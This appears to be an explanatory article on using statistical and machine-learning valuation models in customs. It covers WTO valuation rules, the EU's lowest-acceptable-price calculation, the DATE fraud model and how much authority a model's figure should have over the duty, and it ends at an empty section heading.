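# Algorithmic valuation in customs: whether a model's figure should set the duty or only inform the officer

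## How customs value is set and disputed

Algorithmic valuation in customs is the use of statistical or machine-learning systems to estimate the value of imported goods. Customs agencies need this value because import duty is usually *ad valorem*, meaning it is a percentage of the goods' value rather than a fixed sum per item or per kilogram. The value used to calculate the duty is called the customs value. Governments also use it to collect national taxes and compile trade statistics, according to *What is Customs Valuation?* by the World Customs Organization (WCO), an intergovernmental body that advises customs administrations.

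An importer first files a customs declaration that describes the goods and states their value, known as the declared value. An agency that distrusts declared values can check them against a valuation model, which is any automated method, from a simple average to a neural network, that produces a price, a price range or a suspicion score for a consignment. The agency may use the output for screening, which means choosing which declarations an officer examines, or for determination, which means letting the output fix the customs value and with it the duty owed. Ghana moved towards determination in 2026, when its revenue authority made an AI system named Publican the primary basis for import valuation, as the lawyer Francis Timore Boi recounts in Modern Ghana.

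In an invented example used from here on, an importer brings in 1,000 kg of shirts and declares a price of $4 a kilogram. The duty rate is 20%. The customs agency's database holds an average price of $10 a kilogram for imported shirts (the benchmark), and the agency regards any price under $5 a kilogram (the threshold) as suspiciously low.

| Figure used as customs value | Price per kg | Value of the consignment | Duty at 20% |
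|---|---|---|---|
| Declared value | $4 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Threshold | $5 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Benchmark average | $10 | $10,000 | $2,000 |

The question is which of these figures may bind the importer, and after what steps. The importer may have lied about the declared price, and the benchmark may be based on other people's shirts. The agency set the $5 threshold to decide when to check a declaration, and nobody claims that anyone paid that price.

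### Why undervaluation pays, and why it is hard to see

Undervaluation means declaring a value below the true price to pay less duty and tax. The importer doesn't have to change anything about the cargo. The duty saved is the duty rate times the amount hidden. If 1,000 kilograms of shirts really cost $10 a kilogram and the duty is 20%, an importer who declares $4 a kilogram hides $6,000 and saves $1,200. At a duty of 50%, the importer would save $3,000.

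Higher tariffs should therefore bring more cheating, and there is decent evidence that they do. In *Estimating Tax-Dependent Compliance*, Bibler, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the retaliatory tariffs that several countries put on American exports in 2018. They estimate that each extra percentage point of tariff lowered compliance by one to two points, and that the decline cost about $3.5 billion in tariff revenue in 2019. Their measure includes lawful avoidance as well as evasion, so it does not isolate false invoices. But they also find lower compliance for differentiated products, whose value is harder for officials to verify, as one would expect if some importers were declaring false values.

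The American tariffs on China offer a more recent but less clear case. China reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States in 2025 than American customs recorded as arriving, a record gap. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) explores fraud as one of the possible explanations. *Tariff Evasion Rises as Importers Slash Declared Values to Cut Costs* (2026), New York Times reporting carried by ABS News Service, says that the average value of the goods in a 20-foot container from China fell by nearly 40% between January 2025 and February 2026, while containers from elsewhere held roughly steady. In that article, Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that China was sending fewer expensive electronics, which would lower the average without any fraud. William George of ImportGenius, which compiled the container data, replied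 that electronics shipped by sea were too small a share to explain much of the drop. Some importers had also found lawful ways to declare lower values, such as using the price at which the manufacturer sold to a middleman instead of the later, higher price.

Declared values for individual products are no easier to interpret. The appliance maker Whirlpool alleged evasion after the declared unit values of some competitors' imports, including gas ranges from Thailand, fell by roughly 50 to 90%. Others suspected data-entry errors, and American Action Forum's *Tariff Fraud or Data Flawed?* notes similar anomalies in imports from countries Whirlpool had not named.

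Part of the trouble is that the tariff code on the declaration, which classifies the product and fixes its duty rate, is far too coarse to pin down a price. More than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs on the Harmonized System, a list of over 5,000 commodity groups with a six-digit code each, according to the WCO's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*. Countries may subdivide these groups, and the United States uses ten digits, but prices still vary widely within a category. Schott (2003), in *Across-Product Versus Within-Product Specialization in International Trade*, divided the value of American imports by their quantity for each product and country. By this measure, men's cotton shirts from Japan were roughly thirty times as expensive as shirts from the Philippines in the same category. Across all manufactured imports in 1994, the most expensive source of a product was on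 average 24 times as expensive as the cheapest.

Some of that spread comes from bad data, since importers misclassify goods and record quantities in the wrong units. But errors alone are unlikely to explain Schott's finding that prices rose steadily with the capital and skill of the exporting country. The figures are three decades old, but the point about the invented consignment doesn't depend on their being current. A declared price of $4 can be honest even when the average for "shirts" is $10.

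### The six methods

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII*, known as the Customs Valuation Agreement, sets the rules for determining customs value and binds WTO members. It lists six methods in a fixed order, and an officer uses the first one that can yield a value.

The first method, set out in Article 1, is transaction value, which is the price the buyer paid or has to pay in a sale for export to the importing country, with prescribed adjustments. Customs needs evidence of the whole payment, which in practice means the invoice, the contract and proof of anything paid outside them, such as a seller's debt that the buyer settled as indirect payment for the goods. Under Article 8, customs adds items such as packing, selling commissions, royalties that the buyer must pay as a condition of the sale, and materials that the buyer gave the factory. If the shirt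 importer had sent the factory $300 worth of buttons free of charge, the customs value would be $4,300 and the duty $860. Customs may add only what the article lists, and only on the basis of objective and quantifiable data. Each country decides whether to count freight and insurance to the port. The WCO's *Frequently asked questions (FAQ) about Customs valuation* therefore warns that the invoice price is not by definition the customs value, though the two are often the same.

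Article 1 sets conditions on the terms of the sale. For example, a price fails if the seller granted it on condition that the buyer also take other goods, and nobody can put a value on that condition. Article 1 does not require the price to be usual for such goods.

Sales between related companies come closest to an exception, because a parent can charge its subsidiary whatever it likes. Even then, customs cannot reject the price because of the relationship alone and must examine whether the relationship influenced it. The importer can end the inquiry by showing that the price is close to a "test value", such as the price of similar goods in sales to unrelated buyers. The WTO agreement allows test values "only for comparison purposes" and forbids customs to substitute them for the price. It also sets no fixed percentage for "close", because a small gap may matter for one kind of goods and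 a large gap may be harmless for another. The idea of a figure that informs a judgment without replacing the price therefore predates valuation software, although here the importer uses the figure, not the officer.

If the transaction value can't be used, the officer turns to identical goods (Article 2), which are the same in all respects, including quality and reputation, and come from the same country of production. The officer needs evidence of an actual earlier sale of such goods, exported at about the same time, at a price customs has already accepted under the first method. The sale should match the consignment in quantity and commercial level (wholesale or retail, for example). If it doesn't, the officer may adjust for the difference only on demonstrated evidence, such as a genuine price list. If several sales qualify, the officer uses the lowest price. For example, if customs had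 accepted $6 and $7 a kilogram for identical shirts, the customs value would be $6 a kilogram and the duty $1,200, which is not among the outcomes in the table above.

The similar goods method (Article 3) works the same way but allows a looser match. The officer needs an accepted sale of goods from the same country that have like characteristics and materials, perform the same functions and are commercially interchangeable with the consignment. The officer also considers quality, reputation and trademark. A plain cotton shirt and a designer one may share a tariff code but still fail this test.

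Deductive value (Article 5) starts from the other end, with the price at which the importer or others resell the goods inside the country. It needs domestic sales records, and figures for the usual profit and costs of such sales. The officer takes the unit price at which the largest number of units went to unrelated buyers (if 500 units sold at 95 and 400 at 90, the price is 95) and subtracts local profit and expenses, local transport, and the duties and taxes themselves. Since the duty depends on the value being sought, a little algebra is needed. With resale price *P*, local profit and costs *C* and duty rate *r*, and leaving other taxes and international freight aside:

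*V* = (*P* − *C*) / (1 + *r*)

If the shirts resell at $9 a kilogram and local profit and costs come to $2.40, the value is ($9 − $2.40) / 1.2, or $5.50 a kilogram.

Computed value (Article 6) is the sum of the cost of materials and manufacture and the producer's usual profit and general expenses. Calculating it requires the producer's own commercial accounts, but the producer is normally abroad, and no country may compel a non-resident to open its books. According to the notes to the agreement, the method will mostly be used between related companies, where the producer has a reason to cooperate. The importer may ask for computed value to be applied before deductive value.

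The last method is the fallback (Article 7), which permits "reasonable means" consistent with the agreement and based on data available in the importing country. Those data must be able to support a relaxed form of one of the earlier methods, and should preferably be customs values already determined. For example, an officer might accept an older sale of identical shirts, or one from another producing country. Article 7 also lists bases that customs may not use, including minimum values.

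A benchmark average fits poorly into this sequence. The second and third methods use the price from a particular sale of matching goods, or the lowest price if there are several such sales, while an average blends many sales of goods that may not match at all. If the $10 figure belongs anywhere among the six methods, it would have to be under the fallback, after the other five have failed. Customs seldom reaches the fallback. The WCO says more than 90% of world trade is valued by the first method, a figure that dates from when the WTO had 161 members.

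### When customs doubts the price

Customs does not have to take every invoice at face value. If it did, the order of methods would protect dishonest importers. Article 17 of the WTO agreement preserves the right of customs administrations to satisfy themselves that a declaration is true, and an annex adds that they may expect the importer's full cooperation. A separate 1994 text, the WTO's *Decision Regarding Cases Where Customs Administrations Have Reasons to Doubt the Truth*, sets out how they go from suspicion to rejection. Ministers drafted it and invited the WTO's valuation committee to adopt it, and the committee did so on 12 May 1995, according to the WCO's *Decisions taken by the Committee on Customs Valuation*.

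The procedure runs as follows.

1. Customs has reason to doubt the particulars or documents behind a declared value. It may then ask the importer for an explanation and for evidence that the value is the total amount paid or payable, adjusted under Article 8.
2. The importer answers, or fails to.
3. If customs still has reasonable doubts, it may treat the first method as unusable.
4. Before it takes a final decision, customs must tell the importer its grounds for doubt, in writing if the importer asks, and allow a reasonable opportunity to respond.
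5. Customs gives the importer its final decision in writing, with the grounds.

The importer has to show that the buyer paid $4 a kilogram, not that $4 is a normal price for shirts. A contract, a bank transfer of $4,000 and an e-mail exchange about a cancelled order might settle the doubt completely, and the duty is then $800, however far the benchmark is above the declared price.

Customs can reject the declared value if doubt remains after the exchange, including when the importer does not respond, and it does not have to prove fraud. There is a reasonable case for putting the burden on the importer, who holds the contract and bank records, since the officer cannot reach the seller's books. But honest traders with thin paperwork can have a true price rejected because they cannot document it.

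If the first method cannot be used, the officer must go down the list of other methods, beginning with identical goods, rather than adopt the benchmark. The agreement's introductory commentary calls for consultation with the importer at this stage, because each side may know of comparable sales that the other has not seen. Rejecting $4 and arriving at $10 are separate steps, each with its own evidence. An agency that writes "declared $4, system value $10, duty $2,000" has skipped the consultation and the other methods.

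While this goes on, Article 13 of the WTO agreement lets the importer withdraw the shirts from customs by guaranteeing the duty that may finally be due, for example by paying $800 and depositing the other $1,200. The importer can also ask for a written explanation of how customs reached its value, and can appeal without penalty, ultimately to a court. A country may require payment of the full assessed duty before it hears the appeal, so a wrong figure can leave a small trader without that money for as long as the dispute lasts.

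The ministers did not define the "reason to doubt" that lets customs start asking questions, or the "reasonable doubts" that let it reject the declared price. They also did not specify where a doubt may come from. An officer's hunch about the fabric or a tip from a competitor might be enough. They did not settle whether a number from a database would be enough and, if so, for which of the two.

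## What valuation models compute and how they go wrong

A figure from a database can justify doubting an invoice, or even replacing the price on it, depending on what the figure measures. Software can compare a declared price with four different kinds of figure.

| Output | What it might be for the shirts | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past prices | $10 a kilogram | Other importers' shirts |
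| Threshold | $5 a kilogram | The point at which the agency starts asking questions |
| Predicted price | $6.50 a kilogram | This consignment, as far as its recorded features allow |
| Probability of fraud | 0.7 | The chance that an inspection would find undervaluation |

The average is a value, though not the value of this consignment. The threshold is a cutoff for flagging possible undervaluation, not an estimate of value, so an agency could raise it from $5 to $6 without any new information about shirts. *The Robust Estimation of Monthly Prices of Goods* (Perrotta, Cerasa and colleagues, 2020), a technical guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), makes the same distinction. It describes its price estimates as "baseline values", which customs services combine with a decision rule that separates regular trade from potential undervaluation.

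A model predicts a price from the consignment's recorded features, such as its origin, quantity and season. In one example from the JRC guide, a line fitted to EU imports of a Canadian seafood gives an expected value of about €3.76 million for 298.3 tonnes. Perrotta and colleagues explain that this is the average of all the values at which that quantity might trade, weighted by their likelihood. A predicted price is therefore an average too, but over a narrower group of goods, and adding features narrows the group further. A system may also report the spread around its prediction as a price range, as Ghana's Publican does.

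The predicted price is the only one of the four that estimates the consignment's value. But it estimates what goods with these features usually cost, whereas the WTO's first method uses the price this buyer paid. A fraud probability contains no price, so an officer can't tell from a score of 0.7 whether the shirts cost $4.50 or $15.

### How the EU calculates its lowest acceptable price

In 2015 the JRC published a method for estimating "fair prices" from trade statistics, to help determine customs value at the border or in later checks. The name has caused trouble because the WTO agreement also aims at a fair system but means something else by "fair". Perrotta and colleagues recount that the European Court of Auditors preferred "outlier-free average prices". "Cleaned average price" is the plainer term for the EU-wide figure.

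Prodromidis and Lappas (2024), in *The Statistical Tool Used in the EU to Estimate Fair Import Prices*, set out the calculation from the published descriptions.

1. Take one eight-digit tariff code and one country of origin, and look up the monthly value and quantity of each member state's imports in Comext, the trade database of the EU's statistical office, Eurostat. Four years of data give up to 48 months per member state.
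2. For each member state, fit a straight line through these months, starting from zero. The slope of the line is a price per kilogram.
3. Remove the months that lie unusually far from the line, and fit it again.
4. Keep the member states whose line fits reasonably well (an R² of at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit) and take the unweighted mean of their prices. This is the cleaned average price.
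5. Halve it. This is the lowest acceptable price, or LAP.

The second step assumes that value rises in proportion to quantity. With *V* for a month's import value, *Q* for its quantity, *p* for the price and *e* for whatever the line misses:

*V* = *p* × *Q* + *e*

Ordinary least squares then gives *p* = Σ*QV* / Σ*Q*², so months with large import volumes count for much more than months with small ones. Suppose a country imports 10 tonnes of shirts for $100,000 in each of four months, which is $10 a kilogram. In a fifth month, a retailer imports 40 tonnes at a bulk price of $6 a kilogram, for $240,000. The line through all five months has a slope of $6.80 a kilogram. If the third step removes the bulk month as an outlier, the slope rises by almost half, to $10.

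Prodromidis and Lappas object to this. They argue that a low price for a large quantity is ordinary commerce, and that an analyst should remove an observation only if it is wrong or belongs to a different population. In the seafood data, however, the points far below the line came from fraudulent imports into one member state, and keeping them would have lowered the benchmark meant to expose the fraud. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from the statistics alone. Perrotta and colleagues acknowledge that an outlier may be undervaluation, a recording error or unusual but legitimate trade.

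The remaining steps use five invented member states that import shirts from the same country. Prices are in dollars, as in the running example.

| Member state | Price per kg after cleaning | Imports over four years (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | 5,000 |
| B | $7 | 2,000 |
| C | $10 | 1,500 |
| D | $11 | 1,000 |
| E | $16 | 500 |

The unweighted mean is (6 + 7 + 10 + 11 + 16) / 5, or $10, and the LAP is $5. The invented consignment, declared at $4, falls below it. Member state A took half of all the shirts, at $6, but the mean gives E's few, expensive shirts as much weight as A's. Weighting each country by its imports would lower the average to $7.80 and the LAP to $3.90, and the consignment would pass. If A's monthly figures varied too widely to pass the fit test, A would drop out and the unweighted LAP would rise to $5.50.

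One argument for equal weights is that if dishonest importers favour one lax port, weighting by quantity gives that port the most influence over the benchmark. Still, the choice of weights, which has nothing to do with the shirts in a box, can decide whether an officer opens it.

Prodromidis and Lappas raise two further objections, both about reliability. They say the tool's manual accepts a line fitted to as few as four months of data. They also point out that R² isn't well defined for a line without a constant term, which makes it a poor test of which countries to keep. Their publisher, the Centre of Planning and Economic Research in Athens, advises the Greek government, and Greece took the UK's side in a court case over the tool's figures. They are therefore not disinterested, but that doesn't affect whether their statistical points are correct.

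The JRC has since added a monthly version. It fits one line per month across all member states, which gave at most 28 data points when the UK was still a member, and uses data from earlier months when there are too few. The resulting price is more current but relies on less data. In the guide's example of plastic handbags from China, France's prices follow the line closely, while an unnamed member state's prices were well below it from November 2016 to February 2017. The chart can help an investigator decide where to look, but each point is a country's total for the month, so it cannot show which bags were undervalued.

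### DATE, a model trained on inspections

A different approach is to fit a machine learning model to the results of past inspections to find what distinguished the frauds. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) did this in *DATE*, working with the WCO and Nigeria's customs service. Their model is six years old and now mainly of historical interest, but they were open about their data, including its defects.

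For each declaration, DATE uses the importer, the broker, the customs office, the country, a ten-digit tariff code, the quantity, the weight, the declared value with and without freight and insurance, and the tax due. The researchers added ratios such as value per kilogram, and warning flags for importers, brokers, products and origins with a bad record. A hundred decision trees turn these fields into rules, for example "weight over 100 kg and quantity over 5". A neural network then weights each rule according to the importer and the goods. The WCO (2020) compares this to the head of a targeting centre who has reports from 100 risk analysts and relies most on those who know the importer or the product.

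The model has two targets. One is a yes-or-no label for whether the inspection found fraud, and the other is the extra revenue that the inspection raised. Leaving aside a term against overfitting, training minimises

*L* = *L*(fraud) + α × *L*(revenue)

where each *L* is a measure of error and α sets how heavily errors about money count.

Dividing the forecast extra duty by the duty rate and adding the declared value does not give a consignment's customs value. The revenue part of the formula is a squared error, and minimising it pushes each forecast towards the average outcome of similar cases. Suppose that one in five consignments resembling the invented shirts turns out to be worth $10,000 and yields $1,200 more in duty, while the other four are correctly declared and yield nothing more. The best forecast is then $240 for each, which implies a customs value of $5,200, although none of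 the five is worth that amount. The forecast is good for ranking inspections, and the WCO accordingly describes it as an estimate of additional revenue if customs inspects.

Kim and colleagues used 1.93 million Nigerian import records from 2013 to 2017. They trained on the earlier years and tested on 276,440 records from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. The table gives the results when customs inspects only the consignments that the model ranks as most likely to be fraudulent.

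| Share of consignments inspected | Fraud among those inspected | Share of all fraud found | Share of recoverable revenue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 41% | 45% |
| 2% | 81% | 72% | 67% |
| 5% | 39% | 86% | 84% |
| 10% | 20% | 90% | 89% |

The 93% is a small improvement on the 90% that XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method, reached on the same test. DATE's gain in recoverable revenue was larger. When it ranked consignments by forecast revenue, the top 1% held 49% of what customs could recover, compared with 25% for XGBoost.

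The 20% in the last row is close to the best possible result. With fraud at 2.24%, an agency that inspects a tenth of all consignments can never find more than about 22% fraud among them, however good the ranking. Even so, four out of five inspected importers were honest. That error rate is acceptable when an officer uses the ranking to decide what to inspect, but it would not justify having a computer raise the duty on everyone in that tenth.

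DATE's flags were also more likely to be false for established importers than for new ones. Among importers absent from its training data, every consignment in the riskiest 1% was fraudulent, compared with 73% among importers with more than 250 earlier records.

A pilot of screening by model began at two Nigerian ports in March 2020. Kim and colleagues planned first to compare predictions with inspection results, then to give officers the predictions before inspections, and finally to reduce inspections.

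### Later models

Much of the research after DATE concerned countries with less complete data than Nigeria's. The IBS Data Science Group, the research group of DATE's lead author, lists later work on trade patterns that change over time and on active learning, in which an agency inspects some consignments partly to gather data for the model. *GraphFC* (2023) addressed customs data with few known outcomes. *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* (2022) proposed a way for countries with little data to benefit from other countries' models, and noted that many customs offices in developing countries still relied on rules and expert knowledge.

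Some papers from 2025 use no inspection results. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, ran several methods over 100,000 trade records and picked out 1,351 with an unusual price per kilogram. One method was an isolation forest, which looks for records that are easy to separate from the rest. Such methods are attractive because they need no inspections, but they can establish only that a price is unusual. The DATE experiments give a reason for caution. On the Nigerian data, an isolation forest found fraud in only 5.6% of the consignments it ranked in the top 1%, compared with the 2.24% that random selection would have found.

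*Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) applies four layers of tests to United Nations trade statistics for 31 tariff codes, from raw bauxite to household articles, and uses the deviations to identify trade routes where fraud is likely. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data*, looks for products whose volumes rise as their unit prices fall, and reports 93.75% accuracy in flagging high-risk segments of the trade. That model uses UN national totals, which don't include inspection results, so the percentage isn't a rate of proven fraud. Bin Ramli then applied the warnings to company records to make watchlists. The three papers, which are only examples of recent work, all produce leads to follow up rather than figures for a duty bill.

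### Where the errors come from

Tariff codes are the most obvious source of error. Prodromidis and Lappas give the example of an eight-digit EU code that covers men's and boys' overcoats, car coats, capes and cloaks of knitted cotton. A single average for that code combines coats with capes, so it shifts whenever the mix does. Perrotta and colleagues consider the records under one code "reasonably homogeneous" for many commodities. That may be true of chemicals or metals, but it is hard to reconcile with the price gaps that Schott found among cotton shirts. The EU's Court of Justice recognised the same problem in its *Keladis* judgment of January 2026, holding that threshold values lack the goods-specific detail that the earlier valuation methods need, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

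Dividing price by weight adds another error. If a thin shirt weighing 200 grams and a thick one weighing 500 grams each cost $2, the thin shirt costs $10 a kilogram and the thick one $4. Judged by price per kilogram, the thick shirt looks under-declared even when its importer has declared the true price.

Some low prices are simply good deals. Prodromidis and Lappas mention bulk orders, orders placed long in advance, last season's styles and unbranded goods, none of which appears in a model that contains only value and quantity. In clothing, low prices are also a business strategy. In a 2026 report, the campaign group Public Eye calculates that buyers pay 30% less for imported cotton T-shirts than they did 25 years ago, after adjusting for EU inflation, because they have moved their orders to the cheapest places that can supply large volumes.

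Used goods are even harder to value because their price depends on wear. Used cars were the largest group in the Nigerian data. Two of the Toyotas that Kim and colleagues discuss had values of $4,673 and $16,863, and the paper lists no data fields for age, mileage or condition. A model without those fields can only estimate them from weight, tax and the importer's record.

The age of the data also matters. Over 48 months, short price swings are a bigger worry than slow drift. The price of Public Eye's T-shirts rose by about a quarter in 25 years before adjusting for inflation, which is less than 1% a year. Prodromidis and Lappas looked at four broad groups of Chinese textiles, clothing and footwear and found that, within the same four years, the average EU import price in the cheapest month was 25 to 33% below that in the most expensive. Part of that difference may come from a changing mix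 of goods, since their series have the same weakness as the tool they criticise. But an average that includes the expensive months will overstate a price agreed in a cheap one, and the importer who agreed it could not have known what prices would do two years later.

Halving the average leaves room for much of this. An importer who buys ordinary $10 shirts when prices are a third lower pays $6.67, still above a $5 threshold. It takes a second reason, such as a further 30% bulk discount, to bring the price down to $4.67 and trigger a check. The LAP therefore tolerates more error in the average than critics of the average might suggest. This protection applies only while the average is used to trigger checks, because once the $10 becomes the customs value, every error in it directly affects the duty.

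Errors can also enter the data before customs receives it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), a paper on a statistical test for suspicious digit patterns, warns that governments may manipulate official trade statistics to hide economic distress or trade under sanctions.

Customs' own corrections can contaminate the data used to train a model. In Nigeria's system, an undervalued import has two values, the one the importer declared and the higher one officers set after inspection. Because of a technical fault, the DATE team couldn't extract the declared values for the fraud cases, so they trained and tested the model on the raised ones. The frauds in their data therefore looked expensive, with average values 66% above those of a typical transaction. A model fitted to such data may treat a high price as a sign of fraud, when the price is high because customs has already corrected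 the declaration. That sign would be missing at the port, where declarations haven't been corrected yet.

Kim and colleagues disclosed the problem and tried to undo it by multiplying the values and taxes of the fraud cases by 0.6, or by a random number around 0.6. The share of fraud in the top 1% barely changed, and the revenue found in the top 10% fell from 89% to 84%. This is only partly reassuring, because the model uses the ratio of tax to value, which a uniform cut doesn't change. One of their examples is also a little odd, because the model flagged the $16,863 Toyota partly for having a value per kilogram above a certain level, whereas undervaluation would lower that figure. Kim and colleagues interpreted the case as an expensive car on which the importer had paid hardly any tax.

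Simple averages can go wrong in the same way if the database stores the values that customs assessed. Suppose half of all shirts really cost $4 a kilogram and half cost $16. The average is $10, and the threshold, at half the average, is $5. Customs raises every $4 shirt to $10 and records the result. The next average is $13 and the next threshold is $6.50, so customs now questions a declared price of $6 that it would have accepted the year before, even though actual prices haven't changed.

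The last source of error is missing inspection results. Nigeria inspected nearly everything, so the DATE team had a verdict on almost every consignment. Developed countries inspect 5% at most, according to anecdotal reports that Kim and colleagues cite, and learn nothing about the rest. If officers inspect only what an earlier model flagged, a later model trained on their results will have no examples of the frauds that the earlier one missed.

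This bias can be avoided in some cases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a paper on insurance claims, shows that under certain assumptions an insurer can update its model as if it had never selected which claims to investigate. The fraud has to follow the type of model assumed, and the choice of claims must depend only on past observations. Customs would often break the second condition, for example when an officer opens a container because of a tip-off about fraud that isn't in the database.

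Wrong labels in training data are worse than missing ones. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes an experiment in which each new model learned from data that counted earlier models' false alarms as genuine fraud. The model seemed to flag 5% of innocent cases when checked against those data, but the true rate was much higher. A customs agency would make the same mistake if it treated every raised value as a proven undervaluation. If an honest importer paid the extra $1,200 because a dispute would cost more, the next model would learn from that case as an example of fraud.

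### What an error rate means for importers

Suppose 10,000 consignments arrive and importers have undervalued 2,000 of them. A threshold flags 70% of the undervalued consignments and 10% of the honestly declared ones. Both rates are invented, but a threshold with these rates would seem fairly good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undervalued | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
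| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,200 flagged consignments, 800, or 36%, are honestly declared. A vendor could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 10%, because the model flags only one in ten honestly declared consignments. An officer reviewing a flagged consignment needs the 36% figure, because it is the chance that the importer did nothing wrong.

That chance depends heavily on how common cheating is. Suppose the same threshold were applied to 10,000 consignments with the fraud rate of DATE's test data, 2.24%, so that 224 were undervalued and 9,776 were honest. It would flag about 157 of the undervalued consignments and 978 of the honest ones, and 86% of the flags would be false. So an agency can't assume from an error rate measured at one port, or on one product, that flags will be equally reliable elsewhere.

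If the agency uses the output for screening, the 800 wait, and those who can document their price pay the duty they would have paid anyway, plus any costs from the delay. If the agency uses it for determination, it overcharges them. For example, if each had actually paid $4 a kilogram for 1,000 kg of shirts and the agency charged duty on $10, each would pay $1,200 too much, or $960,000 in all.

The 1,400 who did cheat may also be charged the wrong amount. An importer who declared $4 a kilogram but paid $7 owes $1,400 on the shirts, but would be billed $2,000 if the benchmark were used as the customs value. Figures such as DATE's 93% measure how often an inspection finds fraud, not how close a computed price comes to the price paid. To measure that accuracy, an agency would have to compare the model's prices with verified prices for individual consignments and record how often the model was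 too high and by how much.

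## When a model's figure counts as the decision

After its software prices the shirts at $10 a kilogram, a customs agency still has to decide how much weight to give that price. Huggins (2021), in an article on automation in Australian government, quotes an official definition of an automated system as one that "automates part or all of an administrative decision-making process". That definition doesn't help much here, because it covers both software that lists containers to open and software that produces a finished tax bill. A figure can also fix the duty even when an officer handles every file, so it isn't enough to ask whether the computer supports an officer or replaces one.

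### Six levels of authority

The table ranks the uses of a model's figure by how much authority the agency gives it. In every case, the figure is the $10 benchmark and the importer actually paid $4. The ranking describes what agencies can do in practice and does not address which uses are lawful.

| Level | What the figure does | Duty if the importer proves the $4 price | Duty if the proof is incomplete |
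|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Selection | Sends the consignment to an officer | $800 | Depends on the other evidence |
| 2. Question | Justifies asking the importer for proof | $800 | Depends on the other evidence |
| 3. Evidence | Counts alongside the invoice and other records | $800 | Depends on all the evidence, including the figure |
| 4. Presumption | Stands unless the importer disproves it | $800 | $2,000 |
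| 5. Floor | Stops the officer from going lower | $2,000 | $2,000 or more |
| 6. Automatic assessment | Goes onto the bill with no officer involved | $2,000 | $2,000 |

In selection, the model's figure is used only to choose which consignments an officer examines. The declared $4 is far below the model's $10, so the software puts the shirts on an officer's list. The officer opens a carton, reads the contract and decides based on what they show. If nothing is wrong, the duty is $800 and the importer has lost only time. For this purpose, the figure doesn't have to be a good estimate of the price, as long as the consignments selected with it are undervalued more often than the rest.

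When the figure leads an officer to question the declared price, the importer has the extra work of finding the contract and the bank records. The figure still isn't used to calculate the customs value, but it has a legal consequence, because under the WTO's procedure for doubtful declarations customs can reject the declared price if the importer doesn't answer.

When the figure serves as evidence, the officer weighs it against the invoice, the proof of payment and the shirts themselves. The officer may give it little weight, perhaps because the tariff code covers both plain and designer shirts, and may accept the $4 even if the paperwork has gaps.

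A presumption looks much the same on paper and differs only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the importer has an invoice for $4,000 but paid partly in cash, so the bank records don't add up to the full amount. An officer weighing the evidence may still believe the invoice, but one applying a presumption must charge $2,000. Under the WTO procedure, customs would reject only the declared price, and an earlier accepted sale of identical shirts at $6 a kilogram would give a duty of $1,200. A presumption in favour of the benchmark skips the search for such a sale, so this importer pays another $800.

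Whether importers can rebut the presumption also depends on what they have to disprove. Bank records can show that this buyer paid $4 but not that $10 is the wrong average for shirts, so an agency that demands proof about the average makes its presumption almost impossible to rebut. Even a fair rule that accepted bank records would be expensive for honest traders whose records are incomplete. In the earlier example of 10,000 consignments, the threshold flagged 800 honest importers. If a quarter of them had incomplete records, the presumption would overcharge those 200 by $1,200 each, or $240,000 in all.

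Under a floor, perfect records don't help either. The importer may produce the contract, the bank transfer and a letter from the supplier, and the officer may believe every word, but the officer still has to use $10. If *v* is the value that the evidence supports and *m* is the model's figure, then

customs value = max(*v*, *m*)

Under a floor rule, an officer can raise the value above the model's figure but not lower it. Evidence of a $12 price would raise the duty to $2,400, but evidence of a $4 price wouldn't change it. Ghana's 2026 order on Publican includes a floor rule. If an agency lets a supervisor approve lower values on good evidence, the figure binds the officer but not the agency. The figure is then closer to a presumption that can be overridden with a supervisor's approval.

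Automatic assessment gives the figure the most authority at billing, because the software sends the $2,000 demand before any officer has seen the file. But it isn't always the worst outcome for the importer. If the importer can object and an officer then reviews the evidence afresh, the duty may go back to $800. Under a floor, the duty can stay at $2,000 even after three officers in turn have heard the importer's case.

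Automation is also much less worrying when the duty is based on the value the importer declared. Software that accepts the declared $4 and charges $800 has made an assessment without an officer, but no model has set the value. Debates about "automated customs decisions" often fail to distinguish automated assessment from valuation by a model.

### What a signature leaves out

Agencies that want to reassure importers tend to promise that a human makes the final decision, but this promise rules out only automatic assessment. For the shirts, an officer could sign the same form, with a customs value of $10,000 and a duty of $2,000, after weighing all the evidence, after applying a presumption, or because a floor required that value. A real right to have an officer reconsider the bill protects importers better than a ban on automatic assessment.

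A missing signature doesn't show whether an official considered the case, either. Germany's Federal Fiscal Court held in 2019 that orders seizing a debtor's assets don't need an official's signature if automatic equipment issued them (ruling reproduced by Omnilex, 2019). The claimant was a bank that had received more than 1,000 such orders a year. An unsigned order would look the same whether an official had considered the case carefully before a machine printed it or nobody had considered it at all.

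It is more useful to ask what evidence the importer would have needed to pay $800, and whether the officer had the power to accept it. Unlike a signature, the answers show whether the model's figure was a presumption or a floor.

Even those answers describe only the rules. An agency may tell its officers to treat the figure as one piece of evidence and then find that they adopt it almost every time. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they have stopped thinking, since careful officers would often agree with an accurate model. But the agency can compare that rate with the number of false flags. In the earlier example, 800 of the 2,200 flagged importers were honest. If officers charged the model's figure in 98% of the flagged cases, they departed from it only 44 times, so they must have overcharged at least 756 honest importers. Whatever the manual says, a figure with that record is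 working as something close to a floor. (Why officers might defer to it so heavily is a matter for the research on automation bias.)

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

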